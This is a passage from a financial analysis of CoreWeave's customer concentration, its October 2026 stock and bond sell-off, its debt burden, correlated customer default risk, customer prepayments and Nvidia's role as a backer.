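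Anthropic's contribution to the fall should grow slightly once CoreWeave delivers the capacity. Adding the estimated $340 million a quarter at full delivery to September's revenue would lower the concentration index from 0.15–0.19 to 0.13–0.17. This is equivalent to CoreWeave gaining a little less than one equal-sized customer.

The effect on the backlog is about the same size. Without Anthropic's contract, the estimated index for March 2026 would have been about 0.22 instead of 0.20, assuming the contract was in the backlog by then. CoreWeave signed about $87 billion of new business between September 2025 and September 2026, and Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion was 8% of it. Jane Street's contract diversified the backlog nearly as much as Anthropic's.

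Even at full delivery, Anthropic may not appear in CoreWeave's table of large customers. CoreWeave's 2026 forecast, as quoted by Equibles, implies fourth-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion. Anthropic's $340 million would be about 7% of that, below the table's 10% threshold, and its share would shrink further as CoreWeave grew unless Anthropic bought more.

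## The October 2026 sell-off and the risks that customers share

CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40% in October 2026, even though the company relied much less on its largest customers than it had a year earlier. Its customer concentration index had fallen from about 0.46 to about 0.17 in the year to September. Over roughly the same period, the chance of default within five years implied by the cost of insuring its debt rose from about 30% to nearly 63%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026).

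### October's fall

The September and October prices in the table are estimates, calculated by applying the percentage changes reported in the press to a price of $70.37 on the morning of 14 October. That price, 10% below the previous close, comes from *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Plunges 10%* (Prior, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the $102 close of 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | about $87 | −14% |
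| Friday 9 October | about $82 | −20% |
| Tuesday 13 October | about $78 | −23% |
| Wednesday 14 October | about $66 | −35% |
| Thursday 15 October | about $70 | −31% |
| Friday 16 October | about $62 | −40% |
| End of October | below about $53 | at least −48% |
| Friday 4 December | $47.94 | −53% |
| Monday 7 December, early trading | $45.31 | −56% |

The worst day was 14 October, when the shares fell about 15.5% and the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the cause hard to pinpoint. US inflation that morning came in higher than expected, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly rose above 5.30%. Higher government yields make borrowing more expensive for everyone. According to KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*, analysts at BCA Research thought CoreWeave suffered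 more than other technology companies because it is a heavily indebted bet on future demand for data centres. But long-term government yields had fallen back by the evening and CoreWeave's shares had not recovered, so inflation can't be the whole explanation.

CoreWeave may have added to the alarm. That week, one of its founders said the company was exploring investment-grade borrowing, including from insurers, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Such loans would cost far less than 15%, but some investors took the remark as a sign that CoreWeave was about to borrow much more.

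On 15 October the yield on CoreWeave's October 2031 bonds, which it had sold in April, briefly passed 16%. At that yield a buyer pays about 79 cents for each dollar of face value, compared with as much as $1.02 in April. The shares rose 5.9% that day, after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, expressed confidence in CoreWeave and Deutsche Bank called the fall a buying opportunity. They fell 12% on Friday 16 October, which took the week's loss to 25%.

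Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 10% of the insured debt per year that week. The 63% figure follows if lenders would recover half their money after a default. The premium then covers the expected losses at a default rate of 20% a year, and the chance of a default within five years is

1 − e^(−0.20 × 5) = 63%

If lenders would recover only a fifth of their money, the same premium implies a 46% chance of default. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so the true chance is probably lower than either estimate. The premium's doubling within a year is more informative than its level.

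Other technology shares fell too, but much less. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 4.5% that week, according to Yang's *信贷恐慌击穿AI交易*. With a β of 2, CoreWeave's abnormal return for the week was about −16%. An index of chipmakers' shares lost 11%, so CoreWeave did badly even compared with other AI companies. News that OpenAI's revenue was lower than previously reported also hurt AI shares that month.

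CoreWeave's shares later recovered to $56.93, but by 4 December they were 16% below that, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026). They had then lost $54 since the close on the day of the Anthropic announcement. At April's share count, that loss is about $28 billion of market value, more than five times what the company gained on the day of the announcement.

### The November results

CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results on 10 November. Revenue was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier and above the $3.55 billion that analysts expected (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The company made an operating profit of $207 million, its first after three quarterly losses. But net interest expense was $846 million, and the net loss widened to $709 million from $110 million a year earlier.

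Although CoreWeave had become much bigger and much less dependent on Microsoft, interest still took 23 cents of every dollar of revenue, almost exactly the same as a year before. Global Data Center Hub points out that interest is also a problem in the company's fourth-quarter forecast, which implies adjusted operating income (excluding share-based pay) of $747 million to $847 million, against interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion.

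CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September, at an average cost of 7.9%. Lenders could pursue the company itself for $41.6 billion of that. Higher market yields matter to CoreWeave because it must keep borrowing, although they don't change the interest on fixed-rate bonds it has already sold. In the third quarter it spent $9.4 billion in cash on equipment, while its operations brought in $2.0 billion. Borrowing the remaining $7.5 billion for that one quarter's spending at 15% instead of 7.9% would cost an extra $530 million a year.

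CoreWeave raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13.0 billion and $13.3 billion, and its finance chief said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. The shares rose more than 5% in late trading after the results, according to Wheatley, while trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) put the gain at more than 7%. Either gain would recover only a small part of October's loss.

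### Two customers, each with a 10% chance of default

CoreWeave had not announced the loss of any large customer before the sell-off. Investors were worried about its debt, which had grown partly because CoreWeave diversified by adding contracts and had to borrow to buy the equipment for each one. Its quarterly interest bill nearly tripled in the same year that its concentration index fell by about two-thirds.

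The index also measures how exposed a company is to losing one buyer, but not how likely its buyers are to get into trouble at the same time.

Suppose a supplier has two customers of equal size, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, both happen with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they are correlated, the probability is

P(both default) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

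where p is each customer's chance of default and ρ is the correlation, which runs from 0 for unconnected customers to 1 for customers that always default together. With a strong correlation of 0.8, the result is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09, or 8.2%.

| | One customer | Two independent customers | Two customers, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue lost | 90% | 81% | 88.2% |
| Half of revenue lost | | 18% | 3.6% |
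| All revenue lost | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |

The supplier loses 10% of its revenue on average in every case, and the concentration index is 0.5 in both cases with two customers. But adding a second customer makes a total loss a tenth as likely if the two are independent, and only slightly less likely if they are strongly correlated.

This assumes that the supplier can survive losing half of its revenue. If it has so much debt that losing either customer would ruin it, adding a second customer raises the chance of ruin from 10% to 19% when the customers' risks are independent, and to 11.8% when they are strongly correlated. CoreWeave may be closer to this case than its customer list suggests, since losing a third of its 2025 revenue would have left it barely able to pay its interest.

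The same reasoning works for any number of customers. If they all have the same chance of default and the same correlation with one another, the standard deviation of the share of revenue lost (roughly, how far the loss tends to stray from its average) is

√( p(1 − p) × [H + (1 − H)ρ] )

where H is the concentration index. Reducing H from 0.46 to 0.17, as CoreWeave did, lowers this figure by 39% if the customers are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 it falls by 18%, and with a correlation of 0.8 by only 3%.

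CoreWeave's real customers are less alike than those in the example. Microsoft and Meta each have far less than a one-in-ten chance of defaulting, and nobody can measure how correlated defaults are among companies that have never defaulted. The example is more realistic if "default" also covers a customer that pays in full but doesn't renew its contract. Microsoft and Meta could easily do that, at about the same time as the AI laboratories and for similar reasons.

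### What the buyers have in common

Most of CoreWeave's large contracts depend on demand for AI services. The company could cope if users switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, but a general fall in demand would hurt all its large AI customers. Its contracts with trading firms would help, but those firms account for perhaps a tenth of its backlog.

Capital markets are a second link, which was visible on a small scale in October. As CoreWeave's bonds fell, bonds of the data-centre companies Tract, Prime Data Centers and Cipher Digital dropped to their lowest prices since they were issued, according to Wallstreetcn. Volta, the start-up from which Anthropic had agreed to rent $10 billion of capacity, had to offer lenders a yield of more than 11% on a $5 billion loan. Part of the trouble was the amount of debt being sold. By mid-October, borrowers had sold $106 billion of American bonds to finance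 particular projects, many of them data centres, compared with $37 billion in all of 2025.

OpenAI, whose revenue covers less than half of its costs, also depends on investors' willingness to fund it. A long freeze in the markets could therefore leave OpenAI unable to pay CoreWeave just when CoreWeave was struggling to borrow. CoreWeave might then deliver late to its other customers, and some of them could use the delay to leave. Anthropic, for example, gained the right to drop most of its commitment to Lambda when Lambda missed a deadline.

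In the autumn of 2026, a month after CoreWeave's worst week, Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion. Investors were plainly still willing to fund an AI laboratory with fast-growing revenue, but they had become warier of indebted companies that build data centres. If investors do judge AI laboratories and AI cloud providers separately, funding for the two is less correlated than October's headlines suggested.

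CoreWeave's two investment-grade loans backed by payments from Meta give a rough measure of how much market sentiment affects its borrowing costs when the customer stays the same. CoreWeave will pay 3.00 percentage points over the benchmark rate on the second loan, arranged in December, compared with 2.25 on the first, arranged in March, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*. Fitch expected to rate the new loan A-minus, equivalent to the March loan's ratings. The extra 0.75 points cost about $33 million a year on $4.3 billion. That increase is modest, and the new loan's terms are far better than those on CoreWeave's unsecured debt, but having a strong customer did not fully protect CoreWeave from higher borrowing costs.

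The large buyers can also build for themselves. Tunguz (2026) calculates in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in its latest quarter, 56% of the total, while designing their own chips to replace them. Microsoft rented from CoreWeave largely because it was short of chips, and Meta gets much of its additional capacity from others for the same reason. The shortage will end for all of them at about the same time, and each would then have a reason to let its CoreWeave contracts expire, even if demand for AI were still growing.

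### The case that CoreWeave could re-let the chips

CoreWeave's defenders reply that losing a customer hardly matters while others are waiting for capacity. Its near-term capacity was sold out in August, and Intrator said prices for its newest chips were setting new highs, according to Fortune (2026). In November management said chips from Nvidia's two older generations, Ampere and Hopper, cost customers 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. If that is right, CoreWeave could have replaced almost any single customer that autumn and possibly profited from the switch.

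Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick continued to recommend buying CoreWeave's shares, arguing that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that lenders offered more than $8 billion for the $4.3 billion Meta loan. During the sell-off, Intrator told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company and act "irrationally".

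He may have been right about October. The 63% figure is hard to reconcile with a business that had just grown by 42% in three months and had $132.5 billion of contracts. An investor who expected the shortage to last until 2030 should have found the shares cheap at $60.

But re-letting works only while other companies want the chips, so it protects CoreWeave much better against losing one customer than against a general downturn. Even with its existing capacity sold out, CoreWeave also needed capital to finish new buildings before customers would pay to use them. At the end of September, it had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of electricity but was using only about 1.7. Strong demand therefore did little to calm investors who doubted that it could raise the money at an acceptable cost.

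### Customers as lenders

CoreWeave responded by seeking more of its funding from customers. In November it expected to receive about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. That was a large sum even for CoreWeave, but less than its capital spending of $14.5 billion in the third quarter alone. Intrator said customers and hardware partners would supply most of the capital for 2027, with only a "limited amount" coming from outside.

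Customer prepayments were already keeping CoreWeave's operating cash flow positive. Global Data Center Hub calculates that these prepayments rose by $2.13 billion in the third quarter. Operating cash flow was $1.98 billion, so without that rise, CoreWeave's operations would have used about $150 million more cash than they brought in, partly because other customers had not yet paid their bills.

Customer prepayments are a cheap source of funding for CoreWeave. Borrowing $9 billion instead would cost about $710 million a year at its average rate of 7.9%, or $1.35 billion at 15%. Customers may have asked for lower prices in return, but CoreWeave has not disclosed any discounts. A large prepayment also suggests that the customer expects to need the chips and trusts CoreWeave to supply them.

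CoreWeave now depends on the same companies for revenue and finance. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave must provide service in return for prepayments and may have to refund them if a contract becomes cancellable. If it delivered very late, it could lose a customer's future fees and have to return cash it had already spent on equipment. By contrast, a lender usually can't demand early repayment because a data centre is behind schedule, unless the delay breaches the loan's terms.

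More than $3 billion of the expected $9 billion relates to equipment that is already running, so CoreWeave is collecting some fees earlier than it otherwise would. This gives it more cash in 2027 but less in later years, when it must still pay interest and rent.

Customers' ability to prepay also depends on the capital markets, so prepayments are least dependable when those markets are weak, which is when CoreWeave would need them most. Meta and Microsoft could prepay from their profits, but OpenAI would be spending its investors' money and could offer CoreWeave much less if those investors lost confidence.

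On 7 December CoreWeave said it had funded its existing contracts through 2027. The funding included a prepayment of more than $1.5 billion from an unnamed new customer (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*), which raised expected prepayments and deposits to more than $10.5 billion (TMTPost, *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资*). CoreWeave also raised about $650 million by selling shares on the market.

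Another $3 billion came from Jane Street, the trading firm that signed a $6 billion contract in April. It agreed to pay $60 for each unit, made up of one share (or a right to receive one for almost nothing) and a warrant to buy another at $95 until December 2031. CoreWeave described the $60 as a 25% premium to the last closing price. Cape Fear Advisors values the warrant at $18 to $32, so by its estimate Jane Street is paying $28 to $42 for the share itself, less than the market price of $47.94. *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributes a 5.5% fall in CoreWeave's shares in early trading that day to the sale.

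Including the $1 billion it invested in April, Jane Street has invested or promised $4 billion in CoreWeave, two-thirds of what it agreed to pay the company for computing. If AI shares crashed, Jane Street could still pay its fees, but it would now lose much more on CoreWeave and have less reason to rescue it with a third investment.

### Nvidia becomes choosier

Nvidia is the most important of the hardware partners. On its results call of 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said Nvidia would be selective, looking very closely at the soundness of each company and its plans before investing or providing finance (Park, 2026, *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'*).

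Nvidia was still supporting the industry. Its commitments to AI cloud providers fell from $36 billion to $32 billion during the quarter, but the most it could have to pay under financial guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion. However, the commitments take effect only when a provider has financed its equipment and has its data centre running, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them. An AI cloud provider that can't borrow could therefore lose Nvidia's support as well.

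Selectivity could favour CoreWeave, which has running data centres and well-known customers, over newer competitors. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep AI cloud providers in business. Tunguz estimates that these providers and the AI laboratories account for 44.1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, down from 45.3% the quarter before. He argues that squeezing them would leave Nvidia more dependent on hyperscalers that are designing rival chips.

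Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Nebius. If Nvidia's sales fell, it might cut back its support for all of them at once. It would then have less money to lend CoreWeave, and two of CoreWeave's large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, would have less to spend.
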